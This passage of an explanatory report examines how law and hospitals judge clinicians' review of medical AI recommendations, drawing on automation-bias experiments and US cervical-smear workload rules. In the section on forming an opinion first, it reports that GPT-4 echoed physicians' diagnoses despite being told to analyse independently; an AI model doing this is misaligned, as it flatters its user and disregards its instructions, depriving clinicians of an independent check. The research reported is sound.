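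The experiment can't show whether jurors cared that the radiologist looked first or that she looked twice, because both changed together. The difference matters to a hospital because looking first adds little time if she reopens only the scans on which she and the software disagree, while looking twice at every scan might add 50 minutes to a list of 100, at 30 seconds each.

An initial reading is useful evidence because it is easy to prove. If the software hides its answer until the radiologist has recorded her own, the timestamps show that she formed an opinion independently, though not that she formed it carefully. A tired radiologist can type "normal" after five seconds to see what the software found.

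The result also may not apply to the chest scan case. According to AJMC, nobody knows whether a double read reduces liability when the AI misses the abnormality. Jurors might be more lenient toward a radiologist who reached her own conclusion before seeing the same result from the software, or they might decide that she missed the same lesion twice.

All these participants were reading short descriptions of cases online. They didn't discuss the case with other jurors or hear experts disagree. The studies are even weaker evidence about England, because a judge there would have to give reasons for preferring one expert to another. The studies also don't test whether radiologists who read the image before seeing the software's output catch more of its errors, which would require experiments on clinicians.

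### The two stages of transparency

Berz, a legal scholar at Oxford, argues that a doctor has no duty to follow software merely because it is more accurate than the average doctor, since it may be less accurate than the doctor using it or unreliable for the patient being treated. In her view, what the law can expect of a doctor depends on what others have told the doctor about the software at two stages.

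The first stage, pre-deployment transparency, comes before a hospital adopts the software. Doctors need to know what it is for, where its training data came from and where it performs badly. In the second stage, post-deployment interpretability, the software should help the doctor understand in clinical terms why it reached each result, for instance by showing which features of the patient mattered most, how uncertain the estimate is, and whether the patient differs from those in the training data.

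A doctor could have a duty to follow a recommendation only if the software is lawful to use, suits the patient, gives interpretable results and has the backing of a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues clinical guidance in England. Even then, she could reject the recommendation for a good clinical reason.

The same backing would help a doctor who followed a wrong recommendation, but she would still have to use her own judgment. Berz argues that the doctor should respect the software's stated limits and consider whether its answer fits the patient's history and test results. If a mistake could be very serious and the software gives no understandable reason for its answer, she may have to check the answer by conventional means.

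In the chest scan case, the first stage is more useful. If the manual warned that the software often misses lesions smaller than 10 mm, the radiologist had a specific reason to look for small ones herself. The second stage helps less because a map of suspicious areas highlights nothing when the software has found nothing suspicious.

Even when an explanation is possible, it may not help. Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025) note in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability* that explanations of opaque systems are approximations that can mislead, and that doctors can't always use them well. Berz concedes that explanation tools sometimes overwhelm doctors and wants designers to fit them to the way clinicians reason.

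### When the records are missing

The patient may struggle to prove any of this if the hospital hasn't kept the software's output or a record of what the radiologist did with it. Berz argues that English courts could then draw an adverse inference, which means assuming that the missing evidence would have hurt the party who should have kept it.

The idea dates back at least to *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), in which a goldsmith refused to return the stones from a jewel that a chimney sweep's boy had found. The court told the jury to assume that the stones were of the finest quality unless the goldsmith produced them. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), an employer had failed to take legally required noise measurements. When a worker sued over his hearing loss, the Court of Appeal judged his evidence generously and the employer's sceptically.

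However, a gap in the records isn't enough by itself to support an inference. In *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan* (2012), the court refused to draw an inference from a missing call log because nobody had a duty to keep it. Berz concludes that an inference about AI may depend on whether the defendant broke a duty to keep the information, and whether that duty was meant to prevent this kind of gap. With such an inference, the patient would still have the burden of proof but would need less evidence to meet it.

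If the hospital deleted the log showing how long the radiologist had the chest scan open, and it had a duty to keep that log, the court could infer that she had barely looked at the scan. Without such a duty, *Shawe-Lincoln* would make that inference hard to draw. The inference would also be unfair to the radiologist if the patient had sued her personally, because only the hospital controlled the log.

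The EU's AI Act may not close the gap. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the logs those systems generate for at least six months, but the man's cancer was discovered after 14 months. A hospital could have complied and still deleted the logs before he knew he had a claim. The logs might also record only what the software did, not whether the radiologist opened the scan. To help patients, the duty would have to cover records of the reviewer's actions and last at least until the patients' deadline to sue.

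### What professional bodies ask for

Several US states, through legislation or their medical boards, have made clinicians responsible for accepting or rejecting AI recommendations. In an interview for *Are AI tools putting you at risk for lawsuits?* (Shryock, 2026), health care lawyer Dan Silverboard identifies signing off on whatever the software recommends as one of the two main liability risks. He advises doctors to record whether they used AI, whether they followed it and why, and cites North Carolina as a state with guidance on such records. Texas requires doctors who record consultations with AI to check that the record is accurate.

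Such notes would help a doctor defend a reasonable disagreement, but they take time. If the doctor with 100 recommendations and two hours typed 20 words about each at 40 words a minute, she would spend 50 minutes writing. That would leave her 42 seconds to assess each recommendation instead of 72. A hospital could save time by requiring notes only for disagreements, but that would add work to disagreeing, which already carries more legal risk.

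Guidance for hospitals says more about managing software than about reviewing its recommendations. The Joint Commission, the main accreditor of American hospitals, issued guidance in 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, a group that includes clinicians and industry. Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen, in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, summarise what it asks of hospitals:

- Set up an AI governance structure with clinicians, managers and technical and compliance staff.
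- Test software on local patient data before using it, and keep monitoring its accuracy and bias.
- Train staff for their roles and give them guidance on each tool.
- Report safety problems confidentially, and tell patients when AI directly affects their care, where appropriate.

Their summary doesn't cover how long a doctor should spend on a recommendation or what she should look at. When they wrote, the guidance wasn't yet a condition of accreditation, but courts can treat advice from a reputable body as evidence of what reasonable care requires. A doctor could use the guidance to argue that the hospital should have discovered that the software missed small lesions. Many hospitals would struggle to answer that argument. Palmieri and colleagues cite research showing that 61% of hospitals using AI had tested its accuracy locally and 44% had tested it for bias.

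Hospitals also decide how much time doctors have. Giorgetti and colleagues imagine a clinic that buys accurate software, reduces its doctors' role to checking the results, and gives them more patients because checking is quicker. The doctors then approve nearly everything, and when something goes wrong they become a "liability sponge", taking blame that belongs partly to the clinic and the software's developer. In such a case, proof that a doctor's review was hurried may be stronger evidence of the clinic's negligence than of the doctor's.

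Britain's Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors accused of malpractice, also warned in June that doctors could be fully liable for harm from AI errors, such as a missed lung tumour (Arab48, *بريطانيا*, 2026). The society wants the government to classify AI systems as products under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, so that developers share the liability. A patient would then have to prove that the software was defective rather than that somebody was careless. That could also be difficult, because if the maker states that its software misses 5% of tumours, a single missed tumour doesn't clearly show a defect. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against English hospitals, is preparing guidance on liability for AI.

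### What courts have decided so far

No court appears to have ruled on whether a clinician's review of an AI recommendation met the standard of care. Malpractice cases take years, and most settle privately. Tacconelli and colleagues cite the shortage of real cases as a reason for relying on experiments.

The closest litigation concerns TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery made by Acclarent. It shows surgeons where their instruments are inside the patient's head, and in 2021 Acclarent added AI that can identify anatomy and suggest a path for an instrument. Two patients who had strokes after operations in 2022 and 2023 have sued. One claims that the system gave the surgeon inaccurate information about where the instruments were. Acclarent denies the allegations, and its owner says no evidence links the AI to the injuries.

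In September 2026, a Texas appeal court refused Acclarent's request about disclosing redacted parts of documents in the litigation, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *عندما يصل الذكاء الاصطناعي الطبي إلى المحكمة... من يتحمل مسؤولية الخطأ؟*. The ruling didn't decide whether the system caused an injury or whether a surgeon should have noticed an error. Even a final judgment might offer radiologists little guidance, because they can return to a scan, while a surgeon steering an instrument near an artery can't pause over each position on the display.

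## Experiments on whether clinicians catch AI errors

Every version of the review test assumes that a competent reviewer can notice a wrong recommendation. Researchers have checked this by knowingly giving clinicians wrong advice. Clinicians often followed it, even when they had long experience, training in AI or an explanation on the screen. In other experiments, clinicians rejected good advice and did worse than the software alone.

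### Two studies from 2023

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard score that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting categories, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

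| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists averaged more than 15 years' experience, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). They did much better than less experienced radiologists when the AI's suggestion was wrong, but still misread more than half of those mammograms. So a legal check of a reviewer's qualifications, such as Iowa's attestation, is relevant but falls well short of proving that she will catch errors. The study compared wrong suggestions only with right ones, so the radiologists might have misread some of the 12 mammograms even without a suggestion.

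Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, along with chest X-rays. The clinicians had to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. A standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points.

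Half the clinicians also saw an explanation, an image showing which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on. For the biased model, these parts had nothing to do with the patient's condition. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had considered this obvious and expected clinicians to stop relying on the model. But their accuracy fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between clinicians who saw explanations and those who didn't could easily be due to chance.

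This is a problem for the FDA's exemption for reviewable software, because these clinicians could see at least part of the basis for the recommendation, and that basis was plainly bad. Access to reasons may still be a sensible legal requirement, but a court shouldn't infer from that access that a reviewer noticed what was wrong.

### Planted errors in a chatbot's advice

Language models pose a different risk, because they can give a fluent argument for a wrong diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, describes a randomised trial, run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, that tested how doctors respond to such arguments. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult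 recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician was in scored each diagnosis and the reasoning behind it. Physicians given error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, they lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points.

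Every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether training helps. It does show that 20 hours of training isn't enough to protect patients from bad advice. A hospital that relied on training certificates to prove competence would therefore have weak evidence.

These physicians also had the authority to disagree and the reasonable amount of time that the law often demands for a reviewer. Nobody required them to follow the AI, and about 70% chose to consult it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. They had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, about ten times the hurried hospital doctor's 72 seconds. Such authority and time may both be necessary for good review, but they did not prevent the harm here.

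### Traffic lights and withheld predictions

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tried to help physicians find the errors. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained serious errors in three cases. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a percentage and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation. The percentages and colours came from the average assessment of three language models from different families.

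The physicians who saw the benchmark figure and the traffic light scored 7.6 points higher, with a wide plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9 points. Even so, this is some of the best evidence that a change to the screen can reduce the harm from wrong advice. The trial can't separate the effects of the two signals because the same physicians saw both.

It also raises a difficulty for any law that requires independent judgment. A physician who rejects a diagnosis because its light is red has caught the error, but she may just be trusting three other AI systems instead of ChatGPT. If all three made the same mistake as ChatGPT, she would see a green light on a wrong answer. A regulator concerned with patient safety should probably welcome the signal anyway, but one who wants to know whether a human made the decision would still have to ask what the physician did after seeing the colour.

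Software can instead withhold its answer when it is unsure, a method called selective prediction. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found an overall benefit but also more false negatives, meaning that clinicians missed more conditions that were present. Whether a hospital should use the method therefore depends on which errors do more harm. It could be a bad choice for suspected tumours, for example, even if it reduces the total number of mistakes.

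### Which explanations helped

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, April 2026) reports more encouraging results on explanations. In the experiment, 101 American radiologists received 20 real cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked without AI. The other three groups saw GPT-4's answers, including its own mistakes, in different formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

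| Format | Accuracy compared with no AI | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 5.0 points higher, possibly by chance | 25% to 31% |
| List of five | 2.5 points higher, possibly by chance | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 points higher | 30% |

The last column gives ranges because the results depended on whether the accompanying explanation was right. For the list of diagnoses, the researchers counted how often radiologists chose the first one.

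Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, but they followed its wrong diagnoses about as often as colleagues who saw only its answer. Much of their advantage seems to have come from accepting correct advice more often, and from GPT-4 making fewer errors in that format. When the researchers looked only at cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the step-by-step group no longer had a significant advantage. GPT-4 made only four to seven errors in each format, and not always on the same cases, so the percentages for how often radiologists followed wrong diagnoses are rough.

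The list's poor results are evidence against the FDA's 2022 view that a single answer causes more automation bias than several options. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that seeing five named options makes a doctor less likely to think of a sixth, even when none of the five fits.

Other studies have found little benefit from highlighting the parts of an image behind an AI prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding the highlights raised it to 88.5%, a further increase that could be due to chance.

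How easily the reader can check the explanation may matter most. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's answer was easier than solving the problem from scratch, but could otherwise increase it. If the AI notes that a patient's potassium is too high for a certain drug, the doctor can look up the potassium result in seconds, but to know whether a coloured patch on a scan makes sense, she still has to read the scan herself. A legal duty to give reasons would be more useful if it required reasons that a reviewer could verify in the time she has.

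### Forming an opinion before seeing the answer

Jurors judge a radiologist more leniently if the radiologist read the scan before the software flagged it, but this does not show that reading first helps patients. *Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that people rely less on wrong advice if they must decide before they see it. The clinical evidence is mixed, partly because people who decide first may also make less use of good advice.

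Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared showing physicians an AI's analysis first with having them answer first. They gave 70 American physicians up to six written cases and a version of GPT-4 that they had set up to compare its own reasoning with the physician's. The physicians who saw the AI's analysis first averaged 85%. Those who had to write down their own answers before consulting it averaged 75% on their own and 82% after revising.

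The three-point difference between the orders could be chance, and the trial was too small to detect a gap of that size reliably. The physicians who saw the AI first did 8.9 points better on the final diagnosis and the next steps, which matter most to a patient. According to the abstract posted by Fitton (2025), Peng Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in data from 52 clinical studies, with clinicians gaining more from AI when they saw its answer alongside the case than when they judged the case first.

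Neither result measures how many errors clinicians caught, because average scores can also improve when clinicians accept more good advice. Everett and colleagues planted no errors. But among physicians who answered before consulting the AI, consulting it improved the diagnosis or next steps in 36% of cases and made them worse in 8%, so even a doctor who has already given a good answer may abandon it.

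In the same trial, GPT-4's analysis tended to follow the physician's when it received her answers along with the case, even though its instructions told it to analyse the case independently. In a sample of 58 cases, its output included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when she answered first and 3% of the time when GPT-4 did. A hospital that wants two independent opinions should therefore record the doctor's answer without showing it to the software. A law that required only a timestamped first opinion would not prevent the software from seeing that opinion.

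When both opinions are numbers, researchers can measure how far the advice moved the clinician. The usual formula is

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate).

Suppose a pathologist first estimates that 40% of the cells in an image are cancerous, the software's estimate is 60%, and she settles on 52%. She moved 12 of the 20 percentage points toward the software's estimate, so the weight is 12 ÷ 20, or 0.6. A weight of 0 would mean that she ignored the advice, and 1 would mean that she adopted it completely.

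In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to make numerical estimates from 20 images, first alone and then with AI two weeks later, with a time limit on half the images each time. In a related statistical model, the AI's figure influenced the final estimate nearly as much as the expert's own earlier one. AI improved performance overall, but in about 7% of assessments it led an expert to replace a correct estimate with a wrong one.

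Time pressure made the errors from those reversals larger, because hurried experts relied more on the AI, but it did not make the reversals more common. This suggests that a minimum review time could reduce harm without changing how often reviewers defer to a wrong answer. More experienced and more confident experts relied less on the AI.

The weight of advice would give a court a more exact measure than "independent judgment", but the court couldn't simply treat a low weight as good. If the doctor's and the software's opinions are independent and about equally reliable, averaging them is sensible, which gives a weight of 0.5. If the software is much better than the doctor, a higher weight is better for the patient.

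### When the AI does better alone

In many tasks, the software is right more often than the clinician, and an override is more likely to spoil a correct answer than to fix a wrong one. Experiments with planted errors can obscure this by making every override look like a success.

The trial in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) had 50 physicians diagnose written cases with or without access to GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports a median score of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Access to GPT-4 helped the physicians very little, even though GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than those who worked without it.

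Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues found in 2023 that giving radiologists an AI's numerical predictions didn't improve their performance on average. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) summarises their explanation: the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and overlooked how far the AI's evidence overlapped with their own. Many overrode confident and correct predictions, according to *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026). Radiologists and AI performed so badly together that Agarwal's team recommended giving many cases to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone.

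The pattern extends beyond medicine. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled more than 100 experiments from many fields. Combining people with AI improved on people alone when the people were better than the AI. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54 standard deviations according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the comparison for generative AI, using AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. People with AI beat people without it by 0.53 standard deviations, but did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the people or the AI working alone. The second figure is less certain because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone.

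A little algebra shows why review can reduce accuracy. Let p be the share of recommendations that are right, c the share of wrong ones that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of right ones that she changes to something wrong. Accuracy after review is

p(1 − f) + (1 − p)c.

A doctor's review improves accuracy only if she corrects more errors than she introduces. Suppose four of 100 AI recommendations are wrong. If she corrects two of them but also changes three of the 96 right ones to wrong ones, her accuracy is 95%, lower than the 96% she would have reached by approving all 100 without looking.

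The careful doctor changed five recommendations and her colleague changed none, so a court that treated disagreement as evidence of meaningful review would favour her, even though her results were worse. An override rate can't show whether review is working unless someone also checks which overrides were right. The colleague's conduct still isn't acceptable, since he would have approved 20 wrong recommendations just as readily.

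Accuracy also counts all errors equally. If the two errors she corrected were missed tumours and her three mistakes sent healthy patients for another scan, most patients would prefer her results to her colleague's.

Physicians don't have to lose the benefit of good AI advice. Everett and colleagues tested the same cases as Goh's team, using a version of GPT-4 designed for collaboration. Their physicians scored 85% and 82%, not significantly different from the AI's own average of 87%. Comparing the two trials is imperfect because the later group had more experience with AI, but the results suggest that physicians make better use of good advice when the software helps them compare it with their own reasoning. The hospital and the developer control that design, but most review laws regulate the clinician's signature.

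### What a duty to review is for

If review is meant only to improve accuracy, a legislature should not require it for tasks where it makes results worse. Ezekiel Emanuel and his co-authors come close to this position in an August 2026 essay in JAMA. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), they argue that once AI alone is consistently better than physicians alone, adding a physician to correct its errors will probably make care worse. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some clinical work by 2030. Two of the four authors have financial interests in medical AI, and all four concede that most of the evidence comes from simulated cases.

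A clinician's own judgment can be a poor safeguard. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), physicians without AI chose the best treatment in only 47.1% of complex sepsis cases. But the researchers had picked those cases because their model did badly on them too, so leaving the decision to the model wouldn't have solved the problem.

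A duty to review can have other purposes, but the experiments provide less evidence about them. One is to bring in facts that the software lacks. In most of these studies, the clinician and the AI received the same written case, which removed the reviewer's main advantage. A doctor on a ward can learn that the patient stopped taking his tablets a week ago, much as the reviewer in the Dutch guidance learns of a worker's dentist appointment. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised evidence comes from static text or structured tasks rather than live consultations.

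Review might also protect patients when good software fails, for instance after a hospital changes its scanners. Jabbour's study tested this with a biased model, and clinicians' accuracy fell to about 62%. At best, the clinicians reduced the effect of the model's errors. A hospital that relies on its doctors to detect a broken tool also needs another way to detect it.

Finally, patients may want a person who can hear their side and answer for the decision, even if she is no more accurate than the machine. She wouldn't need to second-guess the software on the part of the task it does better. She could accept its reading of the scan and concentrate on the patient's history, wishes and objections. The 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues offers some support for dividing the work this way. Combinations of people and AI did better when they handled different parts of a task, although the analysis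 can't prove that this was the cause.

It is unclear whether the law would accept a review in which the doctor leaves the scan entirely to the software and considers everything else. The British regulator's draft requires the reviewer to take account of the relevant data behind the decision, so this doctor might fail the test even if they contributed more than one who glanced at both the scan and the other information.

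### From the experiment to the ward

The catch rates in these studies don't predict catch rates in a hospital. Dratsch's radiologists received wrong advice on 30% of the later mammograms, and Qazi's physicians on half their cases. If a hospital's software is wrong only 4% of the time, its doctors have more reason to trust it than the participants did and less practice at finding its mistakes, so their catch rate could well be lower. *Augmentation or erosion?* makes the related point that the mammography study measured responses to a simulated product rather than one in use.

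Fewer patients could be harmed too, because there would be fewer errors to miss. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 assessments with a real model's help. They confirmed a correct diagnosis in 82.2% and corrected their own earlier mistake in 9.1%, and improvements outnumbered losses. A court should therefore distinguish how often a reviewer misses a wrong recommendation from how often patients are worse off because she used the software.

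A doctor with a real patient has stronger reasons to be careful than a volunteer answering questions online, which probably helps her catch AI errors, but interruptions, a queue and a shift to finish probably make it harder. According to an editorial on Jabbour's study, reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, time pressure would probably make errors from automation bias worse. The physicians in Everett's study spent more than ten minutes on each case with AI, which few hospital reviewers could do.

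Most of the experiments also took place in one or two sittings, while a hospital may use the same software for years. Clinicians could learn its weaknesses in that time, or lose the skill they need to notice them. Medical Economics reports that researchers have documented a loss of skill among endoscopists who used AI during colonoscopies. A reviewer certified as competent when the hospital introduced the software may no longer be competent three years later.

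## Cervical smear screening, where the law sets workloads and tests readers

American law already limits a person to reading 100 cervical smears a day and requires everyone who reads them to pass a test each year. It also has a formula for slides on which a machine has chosen the cells the reader sees, which is in effect a workload rule for reviewing algorithmic recommendations.

### The "Pap mills"

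A cervical smear, or Pap test, is a sample of cells on a glass slide. A cytotechnologist, a technician trained to recognise abnormal cells, usually reads it first under a microscope and passes anything suspicious to a pathologist. A slide can hold up to 100,000 cells, and only a few may be abnormal. If the cytotechnologist misses them, the patient gets a normal result.

On November 2, 1987, the Wall Street Journal published Walter Bogdanich's investigation into laboratories that were missing cervical cancers. *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (Paxton, 2010) credits a Journal headline that month about "cut-rate Pap mills" with opening the way to regulation. The Los Angeles Times' *Tarzana Lab to Lose Medi-Cal, Medicare for Cancer Tests* reported that technologists in some laboratories read four times as many specimens as experts recommended, and that some companies paid them per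 specimen. Witnesses told a Senate hearing in January 1988 that as many as 20% to 40% of results were inaccurate (Los Angeles Times, *Senate Panel Backs Stricter Medical Lab Rules*, 1988). Congress passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA) later that year.

The Heritage Foundation's *Cutting Red Tape on Clinical Labs* calls some of the press coverage naive and sensational. The error estimates of 20% to 40% were rough, but Congress didn't need an exact rate to see that paying people per slide encourages them to hurry.

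### The daily ceiling and the individual limit

The workload rules are in section 493.1274 of title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The eCFR's *Analytic Systems*, the government's online text as of August 14, 2026, sets these requirements:

- **Ceiling.** Nobody may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours, counting all the laboratories she works for, and she must take at least an eight-hour workday to do it.
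- **Individual limit.** A technical supervisor, normally a pathologist, sets a limit for each reader based on her measured performance and reassesses it at least every six months.
- **Rescreening.** A senior reader re-examines at least 10% of the cases that a cytotechnologist has read as negative, before the laboratory reports them. The sample must be random and include patients at higher risk.
- **Looking back.** When a patient has a high-grade abnormality or cancer, the laboratory reviews her available normal slides from the previous five years.
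- **Records.** The laboratory records how many slides each person examined and how many hours she spent on them.

The ceiling works out at 4.8 minutes per slide. For anyone who reads for less than eight hours, the laboratory reduces it in proportion:

maximum slides = hours spent examining slides × 100 ÷ 8.

The hospital doctor with 100 recommendations in an eight-hour shift would be exactly at the limit if she did nothing else. If she had only two hours for reviewing them, her limit would be 25.

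A daily limit on slides, unlike a minimum time for each case, lets a reader spend one minute on a plainly normal slide and 15 on a difficult one. An inspector needs only the number of slides and the hours worked to check compliance.

Rescreening measures a reader's accuracy better than it protects patients. Suppose a cytotechnologist reads 90 slides a day as negative for 120 working days, and 1% of those 10,800 slides are abnormal, so she has missed 108. A random 10% sample would include about 11 of them, enough to suggest a problem if colleagues' samples contain three or four. But the other 97 patients would still receive a wrong result.

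### Counting slides that a machine has sorted

In 2003, the FDA approved Hologic's first ThinPrep imaging system. The machine selects 22 fields of view on each slide (Faison, 2012). If the cytotechnologist sees nothing abnormal in them, she can report the slide as negative without examining the rest. Otherwise she has to review the whole slide.

The FDA initially let a reader examine up to 200 slides a day with this system and 170 with a rival one. The instructions didn't explain how to count a slide that she examined both ways, and inspectors disagreed. The FDA settled the counting method in July 2010. The times below come from FDA (2016), except the last, which is the sum of the other two.

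| What the reader examines | Counts as | Time allowed at the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Only the fields the machine selected | 0.5 slide | 2.4 minutes |
| The whole slide, without the machine | 1 slide | 4.8 minutes |
| The selected fields, then the whole slide | 1.5 slides | 7.2 minutes |

The total still can't exceed 100. If r is the share of machine-sorted slides that need a full review, the reader can examine at most 100 ÷ (0.5 + r) of them in a day. The limit is 200 slides if none needs a full review and 160 if one in eight does.

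This gives the reader time to investigate when something looks wrong. If every machine-sorted slide counted as a half, she would have to do each full review in the time allowed for a quick one. Robert Bredt, who inspected laboratories for the College of American Pathologists, told Paxton that some people consider 1.5 too high, because the reader already has an impression of the slide when she starts the full review. Under this weighting, a reader who often does full reviews also gets through fewer slides, which a laboratory that wants volume may not like.

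The formula doesn't protect against the machine leaving out abnormal cells. If all 22 fields look normal, the reader has no reason to examine the rest of the slide. The machine therefore has some of the power of an insurer's software that chooses which requests a clinician sees. Rescreening could expose these misses, but only if the second reader examines the whole slide, which the regulation doesn't expressly require.

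### AI-based cytology

The FDA authorised Hologic's Genius system on January 31, 2024, according to RegDataLab's *510(k) DEN210035*. The system scans the slide, and a neural network picks out cells to show the reader. The FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System* describes a gallery of 30 images, with 30 more available if the reader needs them. Each case counts as half a slide, so a reader can review up to 200 cases a day.

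Hologic's instructions for use, *Genius™ Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius™ Cervical AI Algorithm* (2024), require the reader to review every object in the gallery. If still unsure, the reader should examine the glass slide under a microscope. These instructions have legal force because section 493.1274(g) requires laboratories to follow the manufacturer's instructions for such devices. The law therefore specifies exactly what the reader of an AI recommendation must look at, and the requirement can change with the product. Proving that the reader looked at all 30 images would be harder, since the gallery displays them together.

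Hologic tested the system on 1,994 slides at four laboratories. At each laboratory, three teams of a cytotechnologist and a pathologist read the slides by microscope alone, with the older imaging system, and with Genius. They detected 81.5% of high-grade abnormalities and cancers with Genius and 74.0% by microscope alone. They also raised more false alarms with Genius, correctly classifying 94.8% of the other slides as below high grade, compared with 97.2% by microscope alone. The teams always used Genius last, at least two weeks after the previous round, so some of the improvement might reflect familiarity with the slides.

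The 12 cytotechnologists' median times per case with Genius ranged from 46 to 148 seconds. The fastest reader detected 92.3% of abnormal slides and correctly cleared 93.8% of normal ones. The slowest detected 98.0% but cleared only 72.6%. Across all 12, the FDA found almost no relationship between speed and accuracy.

This is a reason not to treat time as proof of quality, but it doesn't show that hurrying is harmless. The fastest readers may have been the most skilled, and the study didn't require any of them to speed up. They also weren't working on it full time, so it is weak evidence about someone's 200th case of the day. Eleven of the 12 had median times below the 2.4 minutes that the ceiling allows, so the ceiling would hardly have slowed them down.

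The federal regulation had no separate workload limit for AI in August 2026. New York's limit of 80 cervical slides a day has been stricter than the federal one, but the New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026) proposed that month to raise it to 100. The existing rule lets a laboratory director allow a reader up to 96 slides a day if the reader's experience, documented accuracy and test results justify it. The proposal would delete that provision. Directors would still set individual limits and assess users of semi-automated devices every three months, instead of every six, in their first year.

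### The annual test

Everyone who examines cervical smears must take a test at least once a year, under section 493.855 in the eCFR. She has two hours to classify ten slides as unsatisfactory, normal, low-grade or high-grade, and needs 90% to pass. The consequences of failing increase each time:

1. After a first failure, she takes another ten-slide test within 45 days.
2. After a second, she needs extra training, and someone must re-examine every cervical slide she reads until she passes a 20-slide test.
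3. After a third, she must stop reading cervical slides immediately. She can resume only after at least 35 hours of further education and a pass on another 20-slide test.

The eCFR also requires the test provider to have at least three pathologists agree unanimously on the correct answer for each slide, and to confirm any precancerous or cancerous result with a biopsy.

A correct answer earns ten points, but calling a high-grade slide normal loses five points. A reader who does this once and gets the other nine slides right scores 85% and fails. A cytotechnologist who makes the opposite mistake, calling a normal slide high-grade, still earns five points, so she scores 95% and passes. When she is unsure whether a slide is normal or high-grade, she will score better on average by calling it high-grade if she thinks there is more than a 25% chance that it is. This scoring suits a first reader,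 because the slides she finds suspicious go to a pathologist.

Ten slides are too few to measure a reader's accuracy precisely. If each mistake took ten points off the score, a reader who classifies 80% of slides correctly would pass about 38% of the time, and one who classifies 95% correctly would fail about 9% of the time.

The test also differs from daily work. Readers have 12 minutes per slide, two and a half times what the ceiling allows, and they know they are being tested. The regulation still specifies glass slides, so the test doesn't measure how well someone works with an AI gallery. The test is closer to daily work for pathologists who see slides only after a cytotechnologist has screened them, because they may take it on slides already screened by a cytotechnologist in their laboratory.

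### Whether the limits and tests improved accuracy

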